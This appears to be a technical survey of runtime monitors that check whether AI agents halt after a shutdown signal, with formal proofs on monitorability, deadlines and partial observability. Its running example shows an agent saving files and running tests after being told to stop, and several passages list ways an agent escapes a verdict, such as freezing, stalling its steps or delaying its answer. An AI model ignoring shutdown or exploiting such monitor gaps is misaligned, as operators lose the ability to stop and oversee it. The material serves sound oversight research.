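# Runtime verification of AI agents' required responses under partial observability

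## Agents, traces, monitors and verdicts

Runtime verification checks software while it runs. A second program, the monitor, reads a record of what the software does, one event at a time, and checks whether the record satisfies a rule written in a precise notation. Computer scientists developed the method for ordinary programs. In 2026 several research groups applied it to AI agents, in which a language model acts on the world through tools.

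A response obligation requires an agent to do a certain thing once a trigger has occurred. For example, an agent that receives a shutdown signal must halt. Response obligations are harder to monitor than the many rules that forbid something, such as deleting a file without permission. A forbidden act appears in the record as soon as it happens, but a required response that hasn't happened yet may still come.

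### What an agent's run leaves behind

An agent is a language model together with the program that runs it and carries out its tool calls. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool request, such as to run a command or fetch a page, the program executes the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each turn of this loop as four items: the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. These records are enough to check rules about order but not a 30-second time limit, because they contain no clock times. They would show a shutdown signal only if it arrived inside a tool's result.

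In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, Ferrando (2026) collects events from more places: model calls, steps of the surrounding workflow, tool requests, messages to and from other agents, and cancellations. Each event has an identifier, a source, a kind, a timestamp and a body of data. A trace is the sequence of events in a run. The monitor works only with a prefix, the finite part of the trace that has happened so far.

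Model checking takes a mathematical model of a system and determines whether every run the model allows obeys a rule. A positive result is a proof about the model, though not necessarily about the system itself. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart describe model checking as testing whether one set of runs lies inside another, and runtime verification as testing whether a single run belongs to a set, which takes far less computation for most logics. Runtime verification also works on a black box, whereas model checking needs a precise description of the system before anything runs, and that description often has too many states to search.

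Testing is closer to monitoring because both examine only some runs. A tester chooses inputs, runs the system and compares the output with the expected one. Some testers attach an oracle, a program that watches the system and checks its properties, and Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that an oracle is in essence a monitor. The remaining difference is mostly one of emphasis. Testers have to find a good set of inputs and tend to write the oracle by hand, whereas people who build monitors generate them from a formal rule and check whatever run occurs.

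*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026), a study of data-protection rules, gives a reason specific to agents for not relying on testing alone. The model picks the tools and writes their arguments during the run, so the same deployment can comply in one dialogue and break the rule in another, with no change in code, prompt or weights. A hundred clean test runs are evidence that the next run will comply, but they do not guarantee it. A monitor's verdict is narrower than a proof because it applies only to the run that the monitor read.

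### A run with a shutdown signal

Suppose that an agent is repairing a piece of software when its operator tells it to stop. The trace looks like this:

| Event | Time (seconds) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Tool call: list the files in the project |
| 2 | 9 | Tool call: read a file |
| 3 | 16 | Tool call: run the project's tests |
| 4 | 20 | Shutdown signal delivered to the agent |
| 5 | 23 | Tool call: save a file |
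| 6 | 31 | Tool call: run the tests again |
| 7 | 44 | Process exit |

Whether the agent halted when told to depends on which of two reasonable meanings of halting we use. Halt as exit is an event, the end of the agent's process. In the table this happens at second 44, 24 seconds after the signal and within a 30-second limit. Halt as quiet is the absence of any further action by the agent. On that meaning the agent failed at second 23, when it saved a file, and again at second 31.

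Neither meaning implies the other. A process can wait for hours without making a tool call, so it is quiet but has not exited. An agent can also hand work to other systems, and Ferrando points out that a delegated task may continue outside the program that started it. The trace then contains the exit while the work continues elsewhere.

Halt as quiet also requires deciding what counts as an action. Suppose the program around the model had blocked the request at second 23, so that nothing reached the disk. Ferrando separates attempts from effects, and puts a rejected request in the run's audit history but not in its sequence of completed effects. A monitor that reads attempts will report that the agent was not quiet, while one that reads effects will report nothing wrong at that point, and each will be correct about its own rule. An operator worried about damage would want the rule about effects,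 and one checking whether the agent obeyed would want the rule about attempts.

### Always, eventually, and eventually within d

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977, is the usual notation for rules about traces. LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but an agent's trace ends when its process exits. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard fix, which is to make a terminating run infinite by repeating its final state. For a trace of events, this means adding endless idle steps after the exit.

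The two main operators are "always", written G, and "eventually", written F. "Always" means that a condition holds at the present position of the trace and at every later one. "Eventually" means that it holds at the present position or at some later one, with no limit on how much later.

Stating a deadline requires clock times. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, pairs each event with a timestamp and requires the timestamps never to decrease and to grow past every bound, which excludes runs with infinitely many events in a finite time. "Eventually within d", written F[0,d], means that the condition holds at the present event or at a later one whose timestamp is at most d greater. With these operators, and ¬ for "not", the rules for the example are as follows.

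| Rule | Formula | The example run |
|---|---|---|
| After a signal, the process exits | `G(signal → F exit)` | Satisfies it, at second 44 |
| After a signal, the process exits within 30 seconds | `G(signal → F[0,30] exit)` | Satisfies it, with 6 seconds to spare |
| After a signal, no tool call | `G(signal → G ¬call)` | Violates it, at second 23 |
| No deletion before an approval | `¬delete W approve` | Satisfies it, since it contains no deletion |

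The outer G in the halting rule makes the rule apply to every signal, including any that arrive after the first. If the exit had come at second 55 instead of 44, the run would violate the version with a time limit (a bounded obligation) but still satisfy the version without one (an unbounded obligation). Rules of this form are common well beyond shutdown. For example, Elkoussy and Perez use one to require that a research agent eventually follow every search with a citation.

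The operator W in the last row is "weak until", which here means that no deletion occurs before the first approval, and none ever occurs if approval never comes. *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, a catalogue of recurring rule shapes, classifies this rule as "precedence", the ban on tool calls as "absence" and the halting rule as "response". Real approval rules usually also have to track objects. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the typical agent rule as applying to each object separately, so an irreversible action on a file requires prior approval for that same file. The approval must also be an event from a source that the operator trusts; Ferrando notes that a model's own statement that something is approved does not count.

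An agent can break the halting rule by doing nothing, simply by staying alive after the signal. It cannot break the prohibition or the precondition that way, because both concern acts that the agent performs at the wrong time. Reading halt as exit therefore gives a required response, while reading it as quiet gives a prohibition that takes effect at the signal. An operator who wants the agent to have time to save its work could limit the prohibition to tool calls more than 30 seconds after the signal, and the example run would also comply with that version.

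### Three verdicts

A formula is either true or false of a complete infinite trace. For a monitor with only a prefix in hand, Bauer and colleagues use three values, in a scheme that they first proposed in 2006. Let u be the prefix so far, let φ be the rule, and let σ stand for any infinite continuation of u. The verdict on u is

- true, if u followed by σ satisfies φ for every σ;
- false, if u followed by σ satisfies φ for no σ;
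- inconclusive, if it satisfies φ for some σ and violates it for others.

They argue that a monitor needs a third value because having only two is misleading. Their example is a rule from C++ programming that a program must not start a thread before it has finished initialising. The rule is permanently broken if a thread starts first, and permanently satisfied if initialisation finishes first. Until one of these happens, a monitor with two values would have to report the rule as broken or satisfied when it is not yet either.

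The ban on tool calls after a signal illustrates the definition. At second 16, before the signal, the verdict is inconclusive, because a continuation of only idle steps satisfies the ban and one with a signal followed by a tool call violates it. At second 20 the signal has arrived, and the verdict is still inconclusive, because idle steps satisfy the ban but a single tool call violates it. At second 23 the prefix contains a signal followed by a tool call. Every continuation of that prefix also contains both, so none satisfies the ban, and the verdict is false. It remains false at seconds 31 and 44. Bollig proves that a verdict of true or false never changes under further observation, so the monitor can stop once it reaches one.

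Under the definition, the verdict for this ban is never true. However long the agent complies, some continuation contains a signal followed by a tool call. This holds even after the agent's process has exited, because the definition covers all continuations, including ones that no real process could produce. Classical runtime verification, as Bollig describes it, treats the system as a complete black box for which any sequence of events is possible. To exclude tool calls after an exit, the monitor needs an assumption, meaning a statement of which runs are possible. With the assumption that nothing follows an exit, the verdict would be true for an agent that received the signal at second 20 and exited at second 22 without another call.

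A deletion without prior approval makes the simple approval rule false, while an approval before any deletion makes it true from then on. If the rule covers each file separately and new files can always appear, the verdict can never be true, because another file may still appear and be deleted without approval. The halting rule without a deadline never gets a definite verdict under this definition, because every prefix has some continuations that satisfy the rule and others that violate it.

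"Inconclusive" is easy to misread as "passed". If an agent has made no tool call since the signal, its verdicts so far are the same whether or not it is about to make one.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists classify properties of traces by whether a finite prefix can violate them, generally using Alpern and Schneider's definitions. A safety property forbids something bad that cannot be repaired later. Every infinite trace that violates the property has a finite prefix with no continuation that satisfies it. The ban on tool calls after a signal is a safety property, because any run that violates it does so at an identifiable event, as the example run does at second 23.

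A liveness property requires something good to happen, and every finite prefix can be extended to a trace that satisfies the property. The halting rule without a deadline is an example, because adding an exit followed by idle steps to any finite prefix produces a trace that obeys the rule. Alpern and Schneider discuss properties of this form under the name "leads-to", using the example of a guarantee that every request for service is eventually met.

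Here, "safety" refers to the form of a rule, though readers familiar with debates about AI might take it to mean how much harm the rule prevents. The requirement that an agent eventually halt when told to is not a safety property in this sense. Adding the 30-second limit makes it one, because if the agent has not exited by then, nothing that happens later can undo the violation.

Some rules combine safety and liveness properties. Suppose the approval rule required both that no deletion come before approval and that approval eventually come. The first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property, and a monitor can detect violations of only the first. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is equivalent to the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

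Under partial observability, a monitor misses some events or receives some without full detail or exact times. An observation function describes this loss by mapping what happened to what the monitor receives. If the function drops the tool calls at seconds 23 and 31, the monitor receives the same record as it would from an agent that took no action, and it cannot distinguish the two runs from that record alone.

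## Proofs about obligations without a deadline

When the halting rule has no deadline, as in `G(signal → F exit)`, a monitor that treats every continuation as possible can never reach a definite verdict on it. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) prove this for a rule of the same form: every request eventually receives an acknowledgement. They checked all their proofs with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

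### Two continuations of every prefix

Let u be any finite prefix of the agent's trace.

1. Continue u with an exit and then idle steps forever. Every signal in u now has an exit after it, and no new signal arrives, so this trace satisfies the rule.
2. Continue u with a signal and then idle steps forever. The new signal has no exit after it, so this trace violates the rule.

Some continuation of the prefix u satisfies the rule, so the verdict on u is not false, and some continuation violates it, so the verdict is not true either. Since u is arbitrary, the verdict is inconclusive on every prefix.

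By second 31 of the example run, the agent has made two tool calls since the signal, but it may still exit, so the verdict cannot be false. At second 44 it exits, but another signal might arrive with no exit after it, so the verdict cannot be true. Waiting longer doesn't help, because even a year-long record could be followed by an exit or by another signal with no exit after it.

Formula progression, a method many monitors use, shows the same result. After each event, the monitor rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the trace must satisfy. A tool call leaves the halting rule unchanged. The signal at second 20 turns it into `F exit ∧ G(signal → F exit)`, where the added `F exit` records that an exit is due. The tool calls at seconds 23 and 31 leave that formula unchanged, and the exit at second 44 turns it back into the original rule. Amjad and colleagues prove that the verdict is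 true exactly when every trace satisfies the remaining formula, and false exactly when no trace does. The monitor only ever reaches these two formulas, and neither meets either condition, so the verdict is never true or false.

Bauer and colleagues show how to build the smallest machine that gives the correct verdict on every prefix. For the halting rule, this machine has one state and always outputs "inconclusive".

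A monitor can never reach a verdict on the halting rule, because the rule puts "eventually" inside "always". A late exit is always still possible, so the monitor can't return false, and a new signal is always still possible, so it can't return true. The word "eventually" alone doesn't cause this. The rule `F exit`, which says that the process exits at some point, is also a liveness property, but a monitor can return true for it as soon as the exit occurs.

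### Strong and weak monitorability

A prefix is good if its verdict is true and bad if its verdict is false. A property is monitorable in the weak form if at least one finite prefix is good or bad. It is monitorable in the strong form if every finite prefix can be extended to a good or bad one, so a verdict always remains possible. The halting rule has no good or bad prefixes, so it fails even the weak form.

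The names vary between papers. Amjad and colleagues call the strong form "BLS monitorability", after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart. They use "strong monitorability" for a stricter condition, that every infinite trace must reach a verdict after finitely many events. Other researchers call this condition complete monitorability. The table lists the main classes of their hierarchy, each with an agent rule that belongs to that class but to no stricter one.

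| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Every infinite trace reaches a verdict | The first event is a tool call |
| Safety | Every violating trace has a bad prefix | No tool call after a signal |
| Guarantee | Every satisfying trace has a good prefix | The process exits at some point |
| Strong form | Every prefix extends to a good or bad one | The process exits at some point, or the agent never makes a tool call |
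| Weak form | At least one prefix is good or bad | No deletion before an approval, and an exit after every signal |
| Not monitorable | No prefix is good or bad | An exit after every signal |

A property is completely monitorable exactly when it is both a safety property and a guarantee property. Every safety property and every guarantee property is monitorable in the strong form, and every property monitorable in the strong form is also monitorable in the weak form.

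The rule in the weak-form row resembles a policy an operator might write. If the agent deletes a file before any approval, the verdict is false. If an approval comes first, the agent has permanently met the part about deletions. Only the halting rule then remains, and no verdict can come after that point.

Calling a combined rule monitorable can therefore mislead. Suppose a policy requires an exit after every signal and forbids tool calls after a signal. It is monitorable in the strong form, because any prefix can continue with a signal and a tool call, which produces the verdict "false". But the monitor will only report forbidden tool calls. An agent that receives the signal, makes no further calls and never exits will violate the policy without any verdict.

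A further defect of weak monitorability is that two rules can each have it when their conjunction does not, as Amjad and colleagues show with a pair of formulas. An equivalent pair for agents is "the first event is an approval, or an exit follows every signal" and "the first event is not an approval, or an exit follows every signal". An approval as the first event makes the first rule true, and any other first event makes the second true, so each is monitorable in the weak form. An agent that must obey both has to obey the halting rule, that an exit follows every signal, whatever the first event is, so the conjunction is not monitorable at all. In the strong form, the conjunction of two monitorable rules is always monitorable.

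### When exit is final

The impossibility proof assumes that a signal can arrive after the process has exited. If exit is instead final, so that only idle steps can follow it, the example run has just one possible continuation at second 44. That continuation satisfies the rule, so the verdict becomes true.

The monitor can never return the verdict "false", because if a prefix contains an exit, the run has already satisfied the rule, and if not, the process may still exit. Even if an agent ignores the signal for a year, the verdict stays "inconclusive".

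When exit is final, the halting rule is equivalent to `F exit ∨ G ¬signal`, which means that either the process exits at some point or no signal ever arrives. Manna and Pnueli call such combinations of guarantee and safety properties "obligation properties", a use of the word unrelated to response obligations. Amjad and colleagues prove that all obligation properties are monitorable in the strong form, so with final exit the halting rule belongs in the strong-form row of the table instead of the bottom row.

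The rule meets the strong form through true verdicts alone. If an agent receives a signal and goes on making tool calls forever, its infinite trace violates the rule, but no finite part of the trace proves the violation. The strong form permits such traces as long as no prefix makes them unavoidable, and here an exit could always have come next. The operator can therefore get proof that an agent halted, but needs a different rule, such as one with a deadline, to get proof that it failed to halt.

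Whether exit is final depends on the deployment. If another program restarts the agent after a crash, exit is final for each process but not for the agent as a whole, so the monitor has to track which process received which signal.

Every real process ends sooner or later, if only because hardware fails, but adding that fact as an assumption would make the monitor useless in a different way. Every possible run would then satisfy the rule, since even a power cut ten years after the signal would count as an exit. The monitor would therefore return true before the agent had done anything.

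### Stopping for good without an exit event

Sometimes the monitor has no exit event to wait for. With delegated work, for instance, it may receive the resulting tool calls but no event marking the end of the work. The operator can then only require that tool calls eventually stop for good, written `F G ¬call`.

The proof again extends an arbitrary prefix u in two ways. If only idle steps follow u, the agent has stopped for good and the trace satisfies the rule. If tool calls follow forever, the trace violates it. So no prefix can confirm or refute the rule. The same holds if the rule depends on a signal, as in `G(signal → F G ¬call)`, because the violating continuation can begin with a signal.

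This rule is weaker than the ban on tool calls after a signal, which a single call violates. It allows the agent any finite number of further calls, for instance to save its work, so no call can violate it. A long silence does not count as compliance either, and the verdict after a month without a call is the same as after a second.

Amjad and colleagues state the result using a property's "guarantee kernel", the set of traces that can be shown to satisfy the property from a finite prefix. The kernel is empty for both "eventually never a" and its negation, "a happens infinitely often".

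### Provisional verdicts

One response is to let the monitor give a best answer for now. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a four-valued scheme called RV-LTL, which keeps true and false as permanent verdicts and splits "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". To choose between these, the monitor evaluates the rule as if the trace ended at the present event. Without the assumption that exit is final, the example run gets these verdicts:

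| Time (seconds) | Event | An exit follows every signal | The agent stops acting for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Tool call | Presumably true | Presumably false |
| 20 | Signal | Presumably false | Presumably true |
| 23 | Tool call | Presumably false | Presumably false |
| 31 | Tool call | Presumably false | Presumably false |
| 44 | Exit | Presumably true | Presumably true |

For the halting rule, "presumably false" means that a signal has arrived and no exit has followed yet. This is useful information that the three-valued verdict does not provide. But it makes a poor alarm, because the verdict turns presumably false as soon as the signal arrives at second 20. Every agent that receives a signal gets this verdict, including one that exits a moment later.

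The verdicts in the last column are less informative. At second 20 the verdict is that the agent has presumably stopped acting for good, but three seconds later it saves a file. The verdict was based only on the latest event being a signal and not a tool call. Amjad and colleagues make the same criticism using a light that flashes on and off. When the property is that the light is on infinitely often, the four-valued monitor's verdict depends on whether the light was on at the last observation. They call the scheme ad hoc because it applies a logic meant for finished traces to unfinished ones.

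A provisional verdict may change at the next event and is not guaranteed to be right, but it gives every rule an answer. Henzinger and Saraç (2021), in *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring*, note that one published definition of monitorability counts every property of traces as monitorable once "inconclusive" has been split in this way. Under that definition, "monitorable" no longer distinguishes the halting rule from the ban on tool calls.

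### Degrees of violation

Robust LTL (rLTL), which Tabuada and Neider introduced in 2016, replaces the yes-or-no value of a rule with four digits. For a rule of the form "always p", they record whether p holds

1. at every position,
2. at every position from some point on,
3. infinitely often,
4. at least once.

A trace that satisfies the rule gets 1111, and violations range from 0111, the mildest, to 0000. In *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring*, Mascle, Neider and colleagues (2018) built a monitor on this scale by letting each digit be 0, 1 or undecided (?). In their example, a drone must always fly stably. If it wobbles at take-off, the monitor outputs 0???, which changes to 0??1 once the drone steadies. An ordinary monitor would return false at the first wobble and keep returning false afterward.

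They tested the method on 97 formulas that Bauer and colleagues had used. In ordinary LTL, 43 of the formulas are not monitorable in the strong form. In rLTL all 97 are monitorable, but the definition requires only that at least one of the four digits can always still be settled. The results list 27 formulas only as "response". For 25 of these, the ordinary monitor has one possible output and the rLTL monitor has two.

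The halting rule counts as monitorable because of the fourth digit of the output, which carries no information about halting. Here p is the statement "if this event is a signal, an exit follows". A tool call is not a signal, so p holds trivially at every tool call. In the example run, the fourth digit therefore becomes 1 at second 3, when the agent lists the files in the project. The other three digits never settle, because endless signals without an exit would make them all 0, while an exit followed by idle steps could still make them all 1. The output is ???1 from second 3 onwards, whether or not the agent exits.

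The scale also suits this rule badly. If an agent receives a single shutdown signal and never exits, p fails at that event and holds at every later one, so the complete trace gets 0111, the mildest violation available. The digits measure how often p fails, which makes sense for a drone's stability but not for an instruction that an operator may give only once.

Robust semantics can also prevent a monitor from reaching a verdict. Mascle and colleagues construct a formula that is monitorable in ordinary LTL, but after some prefixes a monitor can never determine any digit of the formula's truth value in robust LTL (rLTL).

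### Verdicts judged in the limit

Henzinger and Saraç let the monitor revise its output any number of times, and judge it by the long-run behavior of its infinite output sequence. Outputs and property values are 1 for true and 0 for false. The upper limit of the outputs is 1 if the monitor outputs 1 infinitely often, and 0 otherwise. A monitor is correct "from below" if this upper limit equals the property's value on every trace.

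The halting rule passes this test with a simple monitor that outputs 0 while a signal is waiting for its exit and 1 the rest of the time. If every signal gets its exit, the output returns to 1 after each one, so the upper limit is 1. If some signal never gets an exit, the output stays at 0 from then on, so the upper limit is 0.

For "the agent stops acting for good", a monitor can output 0 at each tool call and 1 at every other event. The appropriate measure is now the lower limit of these outputs, which is 1 if the tool calls eventually stop and 0 if they continue forever, because the monitor then outputs 0 infinitely often. Henzinger and Saraç call this monitoring "from above".

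These outputs match the provisional verdicts in the table above at every event. The limit gives them an exact meaning, but only for the complete infinite trace. At second 31 the monitor outputs 0 for the halting rule, and the operator cannot tell whether the output will stay 0 because the agent never obeys or change later.

A number can be more informative. One of Henzinger and Saraç's main examples is a monitor for the longest response time in a trace, measured in events between a request and its acknowledgement. In the example, the count since the signal would be one at second 23 and two at second 31. If the exit never came, the count would grow without bound. Each value is a permanent lower bound on the longest response time, since later events cannot shorten a response that has already taken a thousand events. The count does not show whether a thousand is too many. Comparing it with a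 fixed limit would settle that, but would also give the rule a deadline.

### Monitoring only the part that can be settled

Ciccone, Dagnino and Ferrando (2022), in *Ain't No Stoppin' Us Monitoring Now*, keep permanent verdicts and accept that some rules will get few of them or none. People who build monitors usually discard a rule that is not monitorable, partly because its monitor may go on using resources with no chance of a result. Ciccone and colleagues monitor two approximations of the rule instead:

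- the smallest safety property that contains it, which has exactly the same false verdicts as the original rule
- the largest guarantee property inside it, which has exactly the same true verdicts.

They prove that both approximations exist for every property. The combined monitor also detects when neither verdict can come any more, and then stops.

The halting rule's safety approximation is the set of all traces because no prefix refutes the rule, and its guarantee approximation is empty because no prefix confirms it. The monitor therefore stops before the first event, so the operator knows from the start that it will never reach a verdict on this rule, whereas an ordinary monitor would output "inconclusive" indefinitely. If exit is final, the monitor determines at the start that a false verdict is impossible and keeps running in case an exit makes the verdict true.

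The approach is more useful for mixed policies. For the policy "no deletion before an approval, and an exit after every signal", the safety approximation is the part about deletions. The monitor reports any deletion that comes before an approval. If an approval comes first, the monitor stops, because only the exit requirement remains. If the example run had contained an approval at second 10, the monitor would have stopped ten seconds before the shutdown signal arrived.

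## Proofs about obligations with a deadline

Without a deadline, a monitor can never return "false" for the halting rule, because the agent could still exit later. Under `G(signal → F[0,30] exit)`, an exit more than 30 seconds after the signal does not count, so if the agent has not exited by then, no continuation can satisfy the rule.

### A verdict from time alone

Suppose the example run goes as before up to second 31, but the exit at second 44 never comes. The signal arrived at second 20, so the agent has until second 50 to exit. The verdict is still inconclusive at second 50, since an exit at that instant would be in time, and it is false at any later moment.

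No event marks the change. The last event is the tool call at second 31, so the prefix is still the same at second 51. A monitor that runs only when an event arrives would keep reporting "inconclusive" until the agent did something else, which a frozen agent may never do. The monitor therefore needs a clock as well as the events.

In *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties*, an extended version of their 2022 conference paper, Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues define a monitoring function V(u, t) that takes both the prefix u and the current time t, which may be later than the last event in u. It returns a verdict of true, false or inconclusive as in the earlier three-valued definition, but considers only continuations whose events all happen at t or later. At t = 40, the possible continuations include an exit at second 45, but at t = 51 they all start too late. The paper's worked example uses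 the same numbers, a trigger at 20 and a limit of 30, and its verdict is false for every t above 50.

To compute the function, they translate the rule into a timed automaton, a finite state machine with clocks that it can reset and compare with constants. The halting rule needs one clock, x, and a waiting state, which means that a signal has not yet been followed by its exit. The signal sets x to 0. A second signal during the wait does not reset x, because the first deadline falls earlier. From the waiting state, the rule can still be satisfied as long as x is at most 30. If the signal arrives at second 20, x is 5 at second 25 and 31 at second 51, so the verdict at second 51 is false. A second automaton, for the negation of the rule, finds the true verdicts in the same way. The algorithm accepts either an event with its timestamp or a time alone, so an operator can ask for a verdict when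 nothing has happened.

The rule with a deadline is a safety property only if timestamps must grow past every bound. Consider a trace with a signal at second 20 and tool calls at seconds 49, 49.9, 49.99 and so on forever, never reaching second 50. It violates the rule because it contains no exit, yet every finite prefix could continue with an exit at second 50. The requirement on timestamps excludes such traces, and every remaining trace that violates the rule eventually passes its deadline. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a certain time has many characteristics of safety, and he accounted for this by defining safety and liveness relative to the progress of time.

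A deadline does not help the monitor reach a true verdict, because another signal may still arrive after the exit at second 44 in the original run and go unanswered. But if exit is final, every run that contains a signal gets a definite verdict by the time the deadline has passed.

Grosen and colleagues tested their tool, MoniTAal, on timing rules for a car's gear controller. They simulated a faulty controller that could change gear up to 150 time units earlier or later than its specification allowed. The monitor caught an error in all 1,000 simulations, after at most 65 gear changes. For a simple response rule like the one about halting, the tool needed less than 100 microseconds per event, so computing the verdict takes little time, at least for rules this small.

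### Elapsed time, steps and events

Checking a limit in seconds requires timestamps or a live clock, and records of agents' runs often lack timestamps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, three collections used to study attacks on agents and unsafe behaviour, and found no timestamps in them. A monitor therefore cannot check a 30-second limit on those runs after the fact.

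A monitor that watches a live run can use its own clock. In *Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems* (2020), the monitor starts a timer when it receives the first event and reports a violation if the second has not arrived when the timer runs out. The clocks of the monitored machines then don't have to agree. But the measured time includes the time that events take to reach the monitor, so if the limit is 50 seconds, an event that occurs at 49 seconds and reaches the monitor at 51 counts as late.

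Checking a limit counted in steps requires only the order of events. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of systems containing language models in which an alarm must go off within k steps of a drift in behaviour. It treats this as a past-time property, a rule that looks backwards from each event. For halting, the monitor checks at each event whether a signal arrived k events ago with no exit since. In the original run, the exit is the third event after the signal, so the run meets a limit of three steps. It violates a limit of two at second 31, when the second event after the signal is another tool call.

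Ordinary LTL can express a deadline of a fixed number of steps by nesting its "next" operator. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* (2015) calls this impractical because whoever writes the rule must know in advance how fine-grained the system's steps are, and because the resulting automata become much larger. An agent's steps are especially uneven in duration, since one tool call may read a file in a few milliseconds and the next may run a test suite for an hour.

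A limit measured in steps cannot expire while the agent is frozen. If the process hangs right after the signal, no further events arrive, so the step count stays at zero and the verdict remains inconclusive. An operator can fix this by having a separate program add a tick to the trace every second, which turns the step limit into a time limit accurate to about a second.

The deadline can also be another event. If a research agent must follow every search with a citation, the natural deadline is the delivery of its answer, and the rule is `G(search → (¬answer W cite))`. The verdict becomes false as soon as the agent delivers its answer while a search still lacks a citation. An operator could similarly require the agent's process to exit before the session closes.

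| Limit | What the monitor needs | When the verdict becomes false | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | A clock | Just after second 50 | Nothing, while the clock runs |
| k events | The order of events | At the k-th event after the signal, if there has been no exit | An agent that freezes |
| Another event | That event in the trace | When that event comes before the response | A run in which that event never comes |

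Time passes whatever the agent does, but the agent partly controls the other two limits because it can slow down its own steps and delay its answer.

### Complete and unfinished sessions

Suppose a log ends at second 31 and records a signal followed by two tool calls, but no exit. If the log is complete, the exit never happened, and the agent has broken even the rule without a deadline. If the log is only a prefix, the exit may still happen. The two logs can be identical line by line, but only idle steps can follow a complete log, while anything can follow an unfinished one.

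Grosen and colleagues distinguish offline from online monitoring by whether the monitor has the whole sequence. An offline monitor does, so it can find that an event never happened even though it eventually had to. An online monitor can never find this, because more events are always to come. Amjad and colleagues likewise reserve finite-trace logics for completed runs, because during monitoring only the observation is finite, while the behaviour continues.

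The monitor therefore needs evidence, from outside the list of events, that a session is complete. The program that runs the agent might write a closing marker, or the operator might know that the machine is off. The end of the file is not enough. If the recorder crashed at second 35, the log ends at second 31, but the agent may have exited properly at second 44. A monitor that treated this log as complete would return "false" even if the agent had obeyed.

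*Assurance of Distributed Algorithms and Systems* also sets a time limit for the whole execution, to check that the algorithm finishes. An operator could go further and close every agent session when such a limit expires. Every session would then be certain to end, and every obligation due by that point would get a verdict.

### A limit that nobody has stated

A developer may promise that an agent halts within some fixed limit without saying what the limit is. Prompt LTL is a notation for such promises. *Prompt Delay* (2016) defines its operator F_P, "promptly eventually", relative to a number k. The condition must hold at the present position or at one of the next k positions. A trace satisfies `G(signal → F_P exit)` if a single value of k works for every signal in the trace.

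This is stricter than the ordinary halting rule. Suppose another program restarts the agent after each exit, and the agent exits one step after the first signal, two steps after the second, three steps after the third, and so on. The agent exits after every signal, but no single k is an upper bound on the number of steps it takes.

The stricter rule still never gets a verdict. Take any prefix u.

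1. Continue u with an exit and then idle steps. The prefix contains finitely many signals, each now has an exit at a finite distance, and the largest of these distances serves as k. The trace satisfies the rule.
2. Continue u with a signal and then idle steps forever. No k is large enough, so the trace violates the rule.

If exit is final, a run satisfies the promise exactly when it satisfies the ordinary rule. Only finitely many signals come before the exit, so some k always covers them.

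Prompt LTL is more useful when a description of the system is available, because methods that use it can look for a limit that covers all of the system's runs, whereas a monitor has only the beginning of one run. *Distributed PROMPT-LTL Synthesis* reports that checking such a description against a prompt formula is PSPACE-complete, as it is for ordinary LTL. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (Jacobs, Sakr and Zimmermann, 2019) proves results for systems whose number of components can vary.

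The monitor can measure response times. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) defines the maximum, minimum and average response time of an infinite trace, counted in ticks between a request and its grant. In the original run, the exit came 24 seconds after the signal, so with one tick per second the maximum is at least 24 and the minimum at most 24. No prefix limits the long-run average, because later responses can outweigh the earlier ones. The measurement refutes any promised limit below 24 seconds, but it cannot refute a promise that sets no limit.

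### Quiet after a deadline

If halting means making no more tool calls, the ban on calls can start 30 seconds after the signal, which gives the rule `G(signal → G(30,∞) ¬call)`. If the signal comes at second 20, the first call after second 50 violates the rule, however late it comes.

Until such a call arrives, the verdict is inconclusive, because the absence of a call never proves a violation and cannot prove compliance while a call may still come. An agent that freezes at second 25 with its process alive therefore breaks the exit rule just after second 50 but does not break this rule. The monitor uses its clock here only to timestamp the calls.

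If a ban on calls has an end time, the absence of calls can prove that the agent complied. Suppose the agent must make no call between 30 seconds and 10 minutes after the signal. Once the 10 minutes have passed without a call in that window, the agent has met the obligation for that signal. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which waiting produces a true verdict. The rule requires an event *a* within the first 10 time units and forbids *b* during the first 20. After an *a* at time 3 and a *c* at time 7, the verdict at time 7 is inconclusive. At time 22 it is true, though no other event has occurred.

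*Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* discusses the rule that "nothing should be observed after an hour". Every infinite trace in which time keeps advancing has events after the first hour, so no trace satisfies the rule, and a correct monitor returns "false" before the system has done anything. A usable quiet rule names the events it forbids, such as tool calls, and allows idle steps so that time can advance.

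### Which timed rules can get a verdict

The weak and strong forms of monitorability also apply to rules with clock times. In 2025 Grosen and colleagues found that an algorithm can decide whether a timed rule is monitorable if the rule is given as a deterministic timed automaton, in which the current state, the clock values and the next event always determine the next state. Their result covers timed Muller automata, which accept or reject an infinite run based on the set of states it visits infinitely often.

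1. Find the hopeless states, from which no continuation satisfies the rule.
2. Work backwards to find every state that can lead to a hopeless one. In these a false verdict is still possible.
3. Do the same for the negation of the rule, which gives the states in which a true verdict is still possible.
4. The rule is monitorable in the weak form if the starting state belongs to at least one of these two sets, and in the strong form if every state reachable from the start does.

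When the halting rule has a deadline, its waiting state is hopeless once x exceeds 30. Any run can reach this point through a signal followed by a 31-second wait, so the rule is monitorable in the strong form. Without the deadline, neither the rule nor its negation has a hopeless state.

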